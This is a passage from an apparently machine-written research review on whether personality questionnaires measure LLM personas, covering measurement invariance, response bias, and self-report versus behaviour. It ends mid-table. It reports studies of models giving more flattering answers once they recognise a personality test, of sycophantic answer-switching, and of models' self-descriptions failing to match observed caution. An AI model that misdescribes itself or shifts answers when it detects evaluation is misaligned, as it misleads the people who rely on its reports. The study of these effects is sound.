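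The same study shows that fit indices can also mislead. GPT-3.5 with demographic personas had an RMSEA of 0.06, the same as the human data, even though most of its loadings were below 0.50. When items barely correlate, almost any factor model comes close to the observed correlations. Psychometricians call this the reliability paradox. A good fit index is therefore evidence for a test only when the loadings are also strong.

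### How a persona can change the score but not the trait

Even if the five factors did appear, researchers would need to know whether the test works the same way under different prompts, a property called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the psychometrician William Meredith's standard definition, which requires respondents with the same trait level to have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Here one group is the model under a neutral prompt, and the other is the model under a persona prompt.

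Psychometricians usually test this in steps, and each step allows a further kind of comparison. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of household water and energy use, sets the steps out clearly:

1. *Configural invariance*: the same items belong to the same factors in each group.
2. *Metric invariance*: the loadings are equal too. Researchers can then compare how traits relate to each other or to other variables.
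3. *Scalar invariance*: the intercepts are equal as well. Only then can researchers compare average trait levels.

A spillover table compares average levels, so it needs scalar invariance. Recall that an item's expected answer is its intercept plus its loading times the trait. Subtracting the neutral answer from the persona answer and rearranging gives three parts:

change in answer = change in intercept + (change in loading × trait level under the neutral prompt) + (loading under the persona × change in trait)

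Only the last part is a change in the trait, and the other two can change the answer without it.

In an invented example, a model answers a four-item agreeableness scale under a neutral prompt and under an instruction to be blunt. Its agreeableness is one unit above average under both prompts, so the instruction has no effect on the trait. Under the neutral prompt, every item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8. Under the blunt prompt, the model treats the last two items, "I speak gently" and "I avoid criticising people", as questions about its manner of speaking. The intercept for "I speak gently" drops to 2.2. The loading for "I avoid criticising people" drops to 0.2, because the model's answer now has little to do with how much it cares about others.

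| Item | Neutral prompt | Blunt prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "I care how others feel" | 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 | 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 |
| "I help people who need it" | 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 | 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 |
| "I speak gently" | 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 | 2.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.0 |
| "I avoid criticising people" | 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 | 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2 |
| Average score | 3.80 | 3.45 |

The score falls by 0.35. A researcher who assumed the loadings were still 0.8 would wrongly conclude that agreeableness had fallen by 0.35 / 0.8 = 0.44 units, and record this as spillover.

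The size of the error also depends on the model. For a model whose agreeableness is one unit below average, the same changes to the test lower the score from 2.20 to 2.15. The blunt instruction would then seem to affect the warm model seven times as much as the cold one, even though it changed neither model's agreeableness. In principle, the errors can also hide a real change by shifting the score in the opposite direction.

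Even without factor analysis, a developer can check which items changed when a persona lowers an agreeableness score. If the instruction was "be blunt", a drop confined to items about manners is roughly the intended effect, while a drop on items about helping people is more worrying.

### What counts as a respondent

Estimating a loading requires a sample of respondents who differ in the trait. In a human test the respondents are people, but for a language model they could be repeated runs of one prompt, different wordings, different personas, or different models. This choice greatly affects the results, and Sühr and colleagues list it among the field's open problems in their later paper.

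*Repeated runs* are the easiest to collect and probably the least informative. In an example from the later paper, the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loaded at 0.60 on openness in a human sample, but at only 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4 without a persona. The factor therefore explained about 36% of the variation in the human answers and 6% in GPT-4's. The paper takes this as a sign that the item doesn't measure openness in GPT-4. But a standardised loading also depends on how much the respondents differ in the trait, and 100 runs of the same model with the same prompt may hardly differ.

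An item's standardised loading falls when respondents vary less on the trait, even if the item works equally well. Suppose an item has a raw loading of 0.6 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. Among people whose trait levels have a standard deviation of 1, the standardised loading is 0.6. Among respondents who vary only a third as much, it is 0.2 / √(0.04 + 0.64) = 0.24, almost exactly GPT-4's result. GPT-4's runs do seem to have varied very little, since 18 of the 60 items had to be left out because it gave the same answer every time. Sühr's team also failed to find the human structure when they used personas, so this objection weakens the example more than their overall case.

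*Prompt wordings* add variation, but it comes from the measuring instrument. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in 13 small open models, each given five personas. For each persona and item, it used every combination of five equivalent versions of the persona text, the task instruction, the item and the answer symbols (1–5, A–E and so on). All 625 resulting prompts should get the same answer. On the 44-item Big Five test, the answers to two of these prompts typically differed by about half a scale point to a full point. Changing the task instruction or the answer symbols usually affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the item.

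For many items, the four kinds of rewording together explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did. The persona's share grew with model size, but rewording still explained more for some items in the largest models tested, which had 14 billion parameters. The result may not carry over to much larger models. The team acknowledges that the five personas may have contained little information about personality, which would make the wording look more important.

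Wording effects can also be mistaken for personality. If one version of the instructions pushes a model towards the top of the scale, all the forward-keyed items rise together, and a factor analysis will find a factor. In Serapio-García's sample, the wording may instead have had too little effect. Petrov's team reused the design but didn't vary the instructions or the presentation of the scale, because Serapio-García's team had found that these made no substantial difference. If that is right, Serapio-García's 1,250 respondents are close to 50 respondents counted 25 times each, which is far too few to find five factors in 300 items. Serapio-García's team gives the repeated personas as one reason why a conventional factor analysis wasn't appropriate. Sühr's sample of 100 personas is also small for a five-factor model of 60 items, and small samples tend to make such models look worse than they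 are.

A study of persona instructions should use personas as its respondents, but those personas have to differ in personality. A typical description in Serapio-García's set mentions only gardening, photography, travel and baking pies, which gives a model very little information about how anxious or hardworking the character is. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) instead used interviews designed to draw out personality, and the resulting variation was more like that among people.

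Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, built each persona from a real person's answers. They had 272 Taiwanese students complete seven questionnaires on topics such as empathy, loneliness and the Big Five. They then showed a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to fill in the other six as that student. They repeated this for every student and every questionnaire, with 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

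The larger models reproduced the pattern of human correlations better, but they exaggerated it. A slope of 1 would mean that a model's correlations were, on average, as strong as the students'. Among the instruction-tuned models, the slope rose from about 0.5 in the smallest to 1.53 in the largest. Some exaggeration is expected because measurement error weakens correlations in human data, but after correction for this error, the larger models' slopes were still between 1.19 and 1.39.

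Different models are the natural respondents for a test that compares products. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five test to 244 models from 49 families. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used new items written for language models. Its five factors include responsiveness, guardedness and verbosity, and none clearly matches a Big Five trait. The factors were almost the same in each half of the data, although the comparative fit index (CFI) was only 0.65, so a poor fit index doesn't prove that there is no stable structure. But factors found by comparing models don't necessarily describe how a single model changes between personas.

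Different samples explain only some of the disagreement, since both original teams used short self-descriptions. The teams also used different kinds of evidence. Serapio-García's team mostly checked whether total scores correlate as they should, and the larger instruction-tuned models did well. Sühr's team checked whether individual items correlate as they should, and every model they tested did badly. Both results can be right, because averaging many items hides much of the inconsistency among them.

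### How each side can reply

Serapio-García's side can say that the critics set a stricter standard than the tests need. Human data also fail the usual fit standards, and psychologists still use the tests because the scores have predictive value. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), Serapio-García presents the method as a way to validate an evaluation and test how well it predicts real-world behaviour. The models in the 2023 experiments are also old. Larger and better-trained models did better in nearly every comparison, and Hsu's results suggest that a model with enough information about a character can infer the rest of that character's profile in a broadly human way.

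The critics' best answer is that a model can produce all of this by understanding the questions. Two tests of extraversion ask about similar things in similar words, so a model that recognises the topic will give matching answers to both. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) provides some evidence for this, since models' answers became less consistent when items contained fewer explicit cues to what they were measuring. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) put 693 questions from 39 psychological instruments to open models and found that most had no consistent persona.

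Sühr and colleagues add that a human-looking score alone is weak evidence. In one human sample, average Big Five scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A program that always answers 3 would therefore get quite human-looking scores, and so would one that always answers 5 on a test with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

The critics have the stronger case on spillover. Serapio-García's results show that capable models can answer a questionnaire in character, and that their answers shift in the requested direction. But the meaning of the items could still change from one persona to the next, and the four validity checks might not reveal this. Until someone tests for it, a change in an untargeted score is best treated as a change in answers, which may or may not reflect a change in disposition.

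### Tests of invariance between personas

No published study appears to have tested measurement invariance between a neutral prompt and a tone such as bluntness in a single model. Sühr's team considered a multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits the same factor model to several groups and checks how much worse the fit gets when the loadings, and then the intercepts, are constrained to be equal across groups. They decided against it because the factor model didn't fit the answers of any of their language models.

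The closest evidence comes from *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), which used language models to generate questionnaire data and compared simulated men and women. The same factors fitted both groups well, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.954. Requiring equal loadings barely changed this (0.953), but requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.932. The study describes its evidence for equal intercepts as limited. A common rule, which *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) applies to comparisons between countries, allows a drop of less than 0.01 at that step. By that rule, the average scores of the simulated men and women can't be compared, because some of the difference may come from the items rather than the trait. Changing only a character's gender seems a milder intervention than telling a model to be blunt, so this result is a reason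 to expect similar problems with a bluntness instruction.

Any developer could run a proper test by giving the model several hundred detailed character descriptions, each one twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with "be blunt". Because the same characters appear in both groups, the analysis would have to treat the two sets of answers as repeated measurements. The test would also need a scale whose factor model fits the answers given under the neutral instruction, which may rule out the standard Big Five tests.

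If only some items shifted, the others could still serve as anchors. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), a paper on comparing Black and white respondents, simulates this approach with eight items. Four have the same parameters in both groups, and the statistical model lets the other four differ when it estimates the gap in the trait. For a blunt persona, items about caring and helping look like safer anchors than items about manners, but a developer would have to check that too.

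## Response bias and a shared answering style across dozens of models

A persona can change a test score without changing the trait by introducing a *response bias*, a tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one option, regardless of the item's content. This bias is easier to detect than a change in the meaning of a single item, because it pushes the answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in the same direction.

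Two studies from 2026 treated each language model as one respondent and looked for tendencies that models' answers share across many questions. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff attribute most of the differences between models on a Big Five test to response bias. Plisiecki and colleagues found that models' scores on 45 questionnaires, many of them on unrelated subjects, largely rise and fall together.

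### Separating a trait from a response bias

Meyer's team describe each answer with this equation:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The midpoint is 3 on a five-point scale, and the keying is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items. The bias is positive if the respondent leans towards the top of the scale and negative if they lean towards the bottom. For example, a respondent with an extraversion of 4 and no bias should answer 4 to "I am the life of the party" and 2 to "I keep in the background". With a bias of 0.5, the answers become 4.5 and 2.5.

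Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Before any reverse-scoring, the two averages are:

forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives an estimate of each:

trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint

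The agreement measure that Sühr and colleagues used is exactly twice this bias, so their result of 0.6 for GPT-4 corresponds to a bias of 0.3 scale points. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a bias of about 0.75 points.

The same two averages show whether a group of respondents differs mainly in the trait or mainly in bias. The midpoint is a constant, so it doesn't affect the covariance between them:

Cov(forward mean, reverse mean) = Cov(trait + bias, −trait + bias)

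= −Var(trait) + Cov(trait, bias) − Cov(bias, trait) + Var(bias)

= Var(bias) − Var(trait)

The covariance between forward and reverse means is negative if the respondents differ mostly in the trait, because those with high forward means have low reverse means. It's positive if they differ mostly in bias, because bias raises or lowers both means together.

The study also assumes that trait and bias are unrelated. Each mean then has a variance of Var(trait) + Var(bias), and dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation. Rearranging gives the share of the systematic variation that comes from bias:

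bias share = (1 + correlation) / 2

A correlation of −1 means no bias variation, 0 means equal amounts of each, and +1 means no trait variation.

### Differences between 56 models

Meyer's team gave the 300-item Big Five test to 46 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and to ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They presented each item in a fresh conversation and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people who had taken the same test.

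In people, the correlation between forward and reverse means ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism. In the models it ranged from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion. By the formula above, bias accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models.

Leaving out the five models that gave the same answer to every item only lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. The results barely changed when the team dropped reverse-keyed items containing words like "not", so difficulty with negation isn't the cause either.

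Larger open models had slightly less bias, but the relation was weak and not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Ten proprietary models are too few to estimate the bias share for that group reliably.

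The other 24 instruments measured willingness to take risks, using both questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In a lottery task too, a model that prefers the letter B looks like a risk-taker if the risky option is always B. Across all 29 instruments, the models' answers became less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 (−0.41 in people). Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but fell to −0.52 on one behavioural task. A high alpha on a mostly forward-keyed scale is therefore very weak evidence that a model has the trait.

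Some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom, so the team doubts that sycophancy explains the bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts, first offering two labelled options and then asking for yes or no. In English, all five chose the second option more often when it became "no". Four of the five also said "no" more often when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. So a developer can't correct for bias by assuming that every model agrees too much.

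The 81–90% figure is a ratio, so it could be high because bias varies a lot or because the trait varies little. Both seem true. In the study's plots, the models are spread out in bias but bunched near the middle of the scale on every trait. Companies train their assistants towards broadly similar characters, so traits should vary less between models than between people.

Models differ in ways that response bias can't explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting or moral each word is. They split the variation in ratings into agreement between models, each model's general leaning, random noise, and each model's own reactions to particular words. Those individual reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average. A model's reactions on 13 of the qualities also predicted its reactions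 on the remaining one better than another model's reactions did. So the trouble may lie partly in the questionnaires, which ask about parties and worries, and partly in how little the models differ on the Big Five.

### A persona that only raises agreement

The two estimates can also be applied to a single model under two prompts. In this invented example, a model takes a ten-item extraversion test, with eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, once under a neutral prompt and once under "be playful". The table shows two possible results under the playful prompt.

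| | Neutral | Playful, only agreement rises | Playful, extraversion rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mean | 3.20 | 3.80 | 3.56 |
| Reverse mean | 2.80 | 3.40 | 2.44 |
| Ordinary test score | 3.20 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Estimated trait | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.56 |
| Estimated bias | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the middle column, the persona makes the model agree 0.6 points more with everything, including "I keep in the background", but its estimated extraversion hasn't changed. The ordinary score still rises by 0.36, to (8 × 3.80 + 2 × 2.60) / 10 = 3.56, where 2.60 is the reverse mean after reverse-scoring. The last column has the same score, but the reverse mean falls as the forward mean rises, as it should if the character has become more outgoing.

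The size of the false effect depends on the test:

false change in score = change in bias × (1 − 2 × proportion of reverse-keyed items)

The false effect disappears only when half of the items are reverse-keyed. This is a serious problem for a spillover table, because its columns usually come from scales with different proportions of reverse-keyed items. A persona that only made the model more likely to agree with any statement could then produce an uneven profile, with some traits rising a lot and others hardly at all. That profile would mostly reflect the wording of each scale's items, even though it might look like a personality.

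Meyer's team show the same thing with real models by scoring each one twice, once from forward-keyed items and once from reverse-keyed items. The two profiles often disagreed, more on risk than on personality. The gap was smaller for the proprietary models but still substantial for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues studied a wider range of questionnaires, covering personality, emotion, values, mental health, relationships and styles of thinking. They gave each item to 50 models in a separate prompt. For each questionnaire, they scored every model on the main dimension along which the models' answers differed. They then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores for each of the 50 models, to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models.

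The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. Thirty-two of the 45 questionnaire scores had a correlation with the first component stronger than 0.5. Models' scores on this component ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, and models from the same company could be far apart. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, a gap of almost two-thirds of the full range.

The 47.1% applies to the summary scores. When a team that included some of the same researchers later analysed 1,308 individual items from the same data, the first component explained 19.2% of the variance. This figure is lower partly because single answers contain a lot of random noise. But each summary score also keeps only one dimension of its questionnaire, which makes the models' answers look simpler than they are.

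The team used three kinds of evidence to interpret the component. First, they tested whether an item's wording predicts how strongly its answers correlate with the component. Items linked to words like "dizziness", "nausea" and "grief" tended to have higher correlations, while those linked to words like "membership" and "catering" tended to have lower ones. Wording explained only about 7% of the variation in these correlations.

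Next, they asked the models to answer as a typical human, and the models disagreed much less. The team built a second score that gave most weight to the items where disagreement fell the most, and it correlated at 0.864 with the component. They took this as a sign that the component reflects how willing a model is to claim human experiences as its own. Both scores use the same neutral answers, though, so the correlation isn't an independent check.

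The third kind of evidence came from three psychology students, who rated 300 items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. The properties included how much the item concerns inner life and its *social desirability*, meaning how good the respondent would look for agreeing. The team used the ratings to predict each item's correlation with the component, for the 289 items with enough data. Holding the other ratings constant, a rating one standard deviation higher on inner life predicted a correlation 0.23 standard deviations higher, while the same difference in desirability predicted a correlation 0.41 standard deviations lower. The intervals for the other four properties included zero.

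Models that score high on the component tend to claim more inner experience and to present themselves less favourably, and desirability was the stronger of the two predictors. All six ratings together explained 22.1% of the differences between items. Some of the rest is noise, since the models repeated their answer only 70.5% of the time when the same item appeared twice with an identical prompt. The 22.1% is a share of the differences between items, so it doesn't mean that inner experience and desirability make up 22.1% of the component.

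### How much of the component is response bias

The scoring method allows response bias to affect scores. If models differ mainly in this bias, as Meyer's team found, then bias will also be the main dimension of many questionnaires, and this alone will make scores on unrelated questionnaires correlate.

The items most negatively related to the component are another reason for caution. One of them is "I often feel lonely because I have few close friends", which seems an odd opposite to the overwhelming emotions at the positive end. Nine of these ten items come from two questionnaires, one on sensitivity to reward and punishment and one on well-being. In the usual versions of both, 1 is the strongest agreement, so a low number means agreement. If the team used the raw numbers, as their formulas suggest, the same models were agreeing with the items at both ends of the component. The reversed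 scoring could also have distorted the estimates for inner life and desirability, though it's hard to tell by how much.

The strongest evidence of bias comes from a later analysis of the same data, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026). It recoded the answers so that higher always meant agreement, and split the single component into two dimensions. One consists of claims of distress, loss of control and personal flaws, and the other of claims of warmth, absorption and a meaningful life. The distress dimension correlated at 0.89 with a general tendency to agree. Of the items that clearly measured distress, 226 were forward-keyed and only 14 were reverse-keyed, so a model that agreed with everything would have appeared highly distressed.

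The team then wrote a questionnaire for language models with some reverse-keyed items on both scales, and 183 open models gave enough valid answers to score. The correlation between the two scales fell from 0.36 to 0.03 after a statistical adjustment for the models' tendency to agree with items. The adjustment is rough because it relied on only four items, but it suggests that much of the correlation came from response bias.

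Response bias probably doesn't explain everything. In 62 of 67 comparisons, a model's score for warmth and meaning was higher after the training that turns it into an assistant, presumably because the developers had trained it to describe itself cheerfully. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models had to answer in a different format before this training.

### "Answer as a human" is a persona instruction

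Plisiecki and colleagues told 50 models to "respond as a representative, average human being would", and not as an AI. They used this prompt to interpret the component, but it is a persona instruction by this report's definition. That makes the study one of the larger tests of how a single persona affects questionnaire answers.

The persona reduced the typical variance between models by about 61%, so it can't have shifted every model's answers by the same amount. That would have left the differences between models unchanged. Answers changed more in models that had been far from the typical human answer than in models that were already close to it.

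In the later analysis, the typical-human persona changed claims of distress much more in some models than in others. On a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), the 12 models that claimed the least distress averaged 0.07 when answering as themselves and 0.41 when answering as a typical human. The average for the 12 that claimed the most barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.55. A developer who tested the persona on one of the second group would have concluded that it had almost no effect. Nearly all of these items were forward-keyed, meaning that agreement counted as a claim of distress, so part of the first group's rise could be a greater tendency to agree with any statement.

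The persona also changed the items' loadings, which is a failure of measurement invariance. The more the models' disagreement on an item fell, the more the item tended to weaken as an indicator of its questionnaire's main dimension (a rank correlation of −0.215). The relation is weak but held up in two alternative analyses. Some of it may have arisen because the models became more alike, since standardised loadings shrink when respondents differ less.

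A third prompt asked each model to answer as itself, using whatever in its own processing came closest to the human experience in question. Under this prompt, the variance between models rose by about 20%, and their ranking changed considerably. On the team's second score, the new ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking under the neutral prompt. A ranking under a neutral prompt is therefore a poor guide to how models would compare under an instruction.

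### Testing for bias within one model

Both studies' main results concern differences between models, and Meyer's team state that they tested each model only in its default state, so neither study shows that a persona's effect within one model is an artefact. Trait and bias could contribute in very different proportions to differences between personas, because a persona is meant to change the trait. Suppose that across a set of personas a model's trait has a standard deviation of 0.8 and its bias has one of 0.2. The bias share is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 6%, even if the model's default bias is large.

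Some evidence suggests that personas reduce the share of variation due to response bias. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave personas to 11 models and found average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 on the five traits of the 44-item Big Five test, similar to those of people. The test's agreeableness scale has five forward-keyed items and four reverse-keyed ones, so a strong response bias would make the answers contradict each other and lower the alpha. Under the response equation above, an alpha of 0.79 on such a scale is possible only if bias makes up less than about 64% of the systematic variation. That is well below the 81–90% found between models, although an average over 11 models could hide some with much lower alphas.

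A balanced test would settle the matter for a particular persona. The developer gives the model equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for each trait, under the neutral prompt and under the persona, and keeps the two means separate:

change in trait = (change in forward mean − change in reverse mean) / 2

change in bias = (change in forward mean + change in reverse mean) / 2

If the instruction "be blunt" lowers the forward mean for agreeableness by 0.5 and raises the reverse mean by 0.5, the estimated trait has fallen by 0.5 and the bias is unchanged. If both means fall by 0.5, the persona has only made the model disagree more. If the forward mean falls by 0.5 and the reverse mean does not change, the estimated trait and the bias each fall by 0.25. The items would then need a closer look, because the persona may have changed the meaning of the forward-keyed ones.

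With several dozen personas, the developer can also correlate the changes in the two means. A strongly negative correlation would show that the personas mostly change traits, or at least answers about traits, and a positive one would show that they mostly change bias. As with any spillover score, the developer should test several wordings of each prompt.

Most scales don't have enough reverse-keyed items for this, and writing good ones takes work. Meyer's team suggest an easier method, reversing the answer scale on half of the items, so that 1 means "strongly agree" on some and "strongly disagree" on others. Nobody seems to have tested this, though reversing the scale on every item didn't help. Reversing half of them should cancel a preference for high numbers or for the last option. It wouldn't cancel a tendency to agree, because a model that agrees with everything could choose 1 on some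 items and 5 on others. Schwager and colleagues included Roman numerals and labels such as "x1" to "x5" among their answer symbols, which would also help to identify a preference for particular symbols.

### Social desirability in a balanced test

Balanced keying doesn't remove social desirability bias. A model that gives socially desirable answers will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is cruel, so its forward and reverse means move in opposite directions, just as they would if it had become more agreeable. The formulas therefore count the whole change as a change in the trait.

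Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that models' scores became more flattering when a prompt contained enough questions for the model to recognise a personality test. GPT-4's scores shifted by 0.81 points on average with the standard items. The shift was still 0.38 points when the team reverse-keyed every item, so a tendency to agree could explain at most part of the original shift.

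Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, studied this within individual models, which makes their work more relevant to personas. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same 50 invented characters, each with a stated level of every Big Five trait. The models took a Big Five test twice as each character, once told to answer honestly and once told to make a really good impression. With ordinary rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression raised agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness and lowered neuroticism in every model, and all 45 changes were statistically significant.

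That instruction asked only for a better impression and left the characters unchanged, but in a spillover table it would seem to have transformed the whole personality. A persona such as "be warm and professional" could have a milder version of the same effect, which would look like an improvement in several traits the developer never mentioned.

To counter response bias, the team paired statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, and asked the models which one described the character more accurately and by how much. This format prevents a model from looking good by agreeing with both statements. With it, only 4 of the 45 changes remained significant. Scores from these comparisons matched the characters' stated traits less closely than the ratings did, though most of the correlations were still 0.5 or higher. The design may explain part of this difference, since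 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

A developer who has only rating scales can still add the instruction "make a good impression" as a row in the spillover table. If a warm persona raises the same traits in similar proportions, a general shift towards answers that make the model look good explains the result more simply than separate changes in five dispositions.

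## Whether what a model says about itself predicts what it does

A questionnaire records only how a model describes itself, even when the answers are free of response bias. Developers worry about spillover because it can affect how the model treats users, for example by making it insult them or refuse harmless requests. In people, self-reported traits predict matching behaviour, though not strongly. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical human correlation at about 0.30.

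Most tests of whether a language model's self-reports predict its behaviour have used questionnaires designed for people. When the scores fail to predict behaviour, the models' self-reports may be inaccurate, or the Big Five may be the wrong traits to measure in them. Juan Manuel Contreras tried to rule out the second explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026) by writing a questionnaire about things language models do.

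### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras started from twelve dispositions that, according to earlier research, differ between models: agreeing with users, treating instructions as fixed, confidence, refusing requests, giving long answers, hedging, originality, dwelling on worst cases, apologising, volunteering extra help, warmth, and disclosing its own views. Each disposition had 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". About half the statements were reverse-keyed. Each disposition also had five scenarios, in which the model picked one of four responses.

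The 25 models came from 17 developers and answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras used runs 1 to 15 to look for factors in the 240 statements, and runs 16 to 30 to check the result. The analysis kept 100 statements and produced five factors:

- *Responsiveness*: adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging with the topic.
- *Deference*: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
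- *Guardedness*: refusing ambiguous requests and acting cautiously.
- *Boldness*: giving original, confident and opinionated answers.
- *Verbosity*: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

The two halves matched closely, with a similarity of at least 0.957 for every factor (1 means the same pattern). This shows that the models' answers are repeatable, but the same 25 models supplied both halves, and a different set of models could produce different factors. Contreras also repeated the analysis, leaving out one developer's models at a time. Most of the structure remained, but the similarity for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

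A model can give repeatable answers about itself that don't predict its behaviour. Shao and colleagues call the distinctive questionnaire profiles of nine models "behavioural signatures", but they didn't compare those profiles with behaviour outside the questionnaires.

### Self-descriptions compared with human ratings

For his behavioural test, Contreras used 20 everyday prompts, four for each factor, that let a model show the trait without requiring it to. One boldness prompt, for example, is a request for restaurant recommendations, which a model can answer with strong opinions or a neutral list. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated how well five statements, one per factor, described each reply in a subset of 300. Three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each scored every reply except those from their own company's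 models.

The table shows correlations across the 25 models:

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Same, corrected for noise | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | | 0.51 |

The correction allows for noise in the scores, which limits how high a correlation can go:

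corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

For verbosity, the reliabilities limit the observable correlation to 0.56, so the corrected correlation is 0.40 / 0.56 = 0.71. The other four correlations stay small after correction, so noisy ratings can't explain why they are small.

The result for guardedness is the most worrying one for anyone measuring side effects on safety. Of the five factors, guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, so people could see that some models were more cautious than others, but the models' own descriptions didn't reflect these differences. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

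Even for verbosity, the self-reports correlated more strongly with people's impressions than with the number of words in the models' replies, where the correlation was only 0.12.

These figures are imprecise because they come from 25 models. The 95% interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The average is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which is low even by the modest human standard. The prompts may also have given the models little chance to show some dispositions. On the four prompts aimed at guardedness, the correlation was 0.35, but that rests on six to nine ratings per model and its interval includes zero. An earlier version of the analysis showed a positive correlation for guardedness across all the prompts, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected a reverse-scoring mistake.

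The rating format may be part of the problem. The statements and the scenarios covered the same dispositions, but their scores had an average correlation of −0.07. So the models' self-descriptions were inconsistent with each other as well as with the models' behaviour.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with AI graders, which many spillover experiments use. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The self-reports and the AI ratings may reflect the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The difference between the two correlations was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and wouldn't survive a correction for testing five factors, but it means agreement between a questionnaire and an AI grader isn't strong confirmation of either.

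All of these correlations compare one model with another, and Contreras didn't test any personas. A model could be bad at describing how it compares with other models and still report changes in itself accurately. Suppose three models rate their own caution at 2, 3 and 4, and people rate it at 3, 4 and 3. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is zero. If a persona then raises both scores by 0.5 in every model, the questionnaire has measured the persona's effect exactly. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to change the persona and measure how both scores change.

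### Personas that moved the answers but not the behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared default prompts with two personas, one agreeable and one high in self-regulation (self-control and persistence towards goals). They wrote each persona in three ways, using methods from earlier studies. The models completed a 44-item Big Five test and a self-regulation questionnaire under each prompt.

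The team tested each persona on a behaviour associated with its trait in people. They tested the agreeable persona for sycophancy by having the model answer a moral dilemma, then showing it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion and recording whether it switched its answer. They tested the self-regulation persona for risk-taking with a card game. The model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.

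The team then tested how well each score indicated whether the persona was present. In the table, 0 means the score gives no information about this, and a larger number means a high score is a stronger sign of the persona. The ranges cover the three ways of writing the persona.

| Persona | Target trait on the questionnaire | Related behaviour |
|---|---|---|
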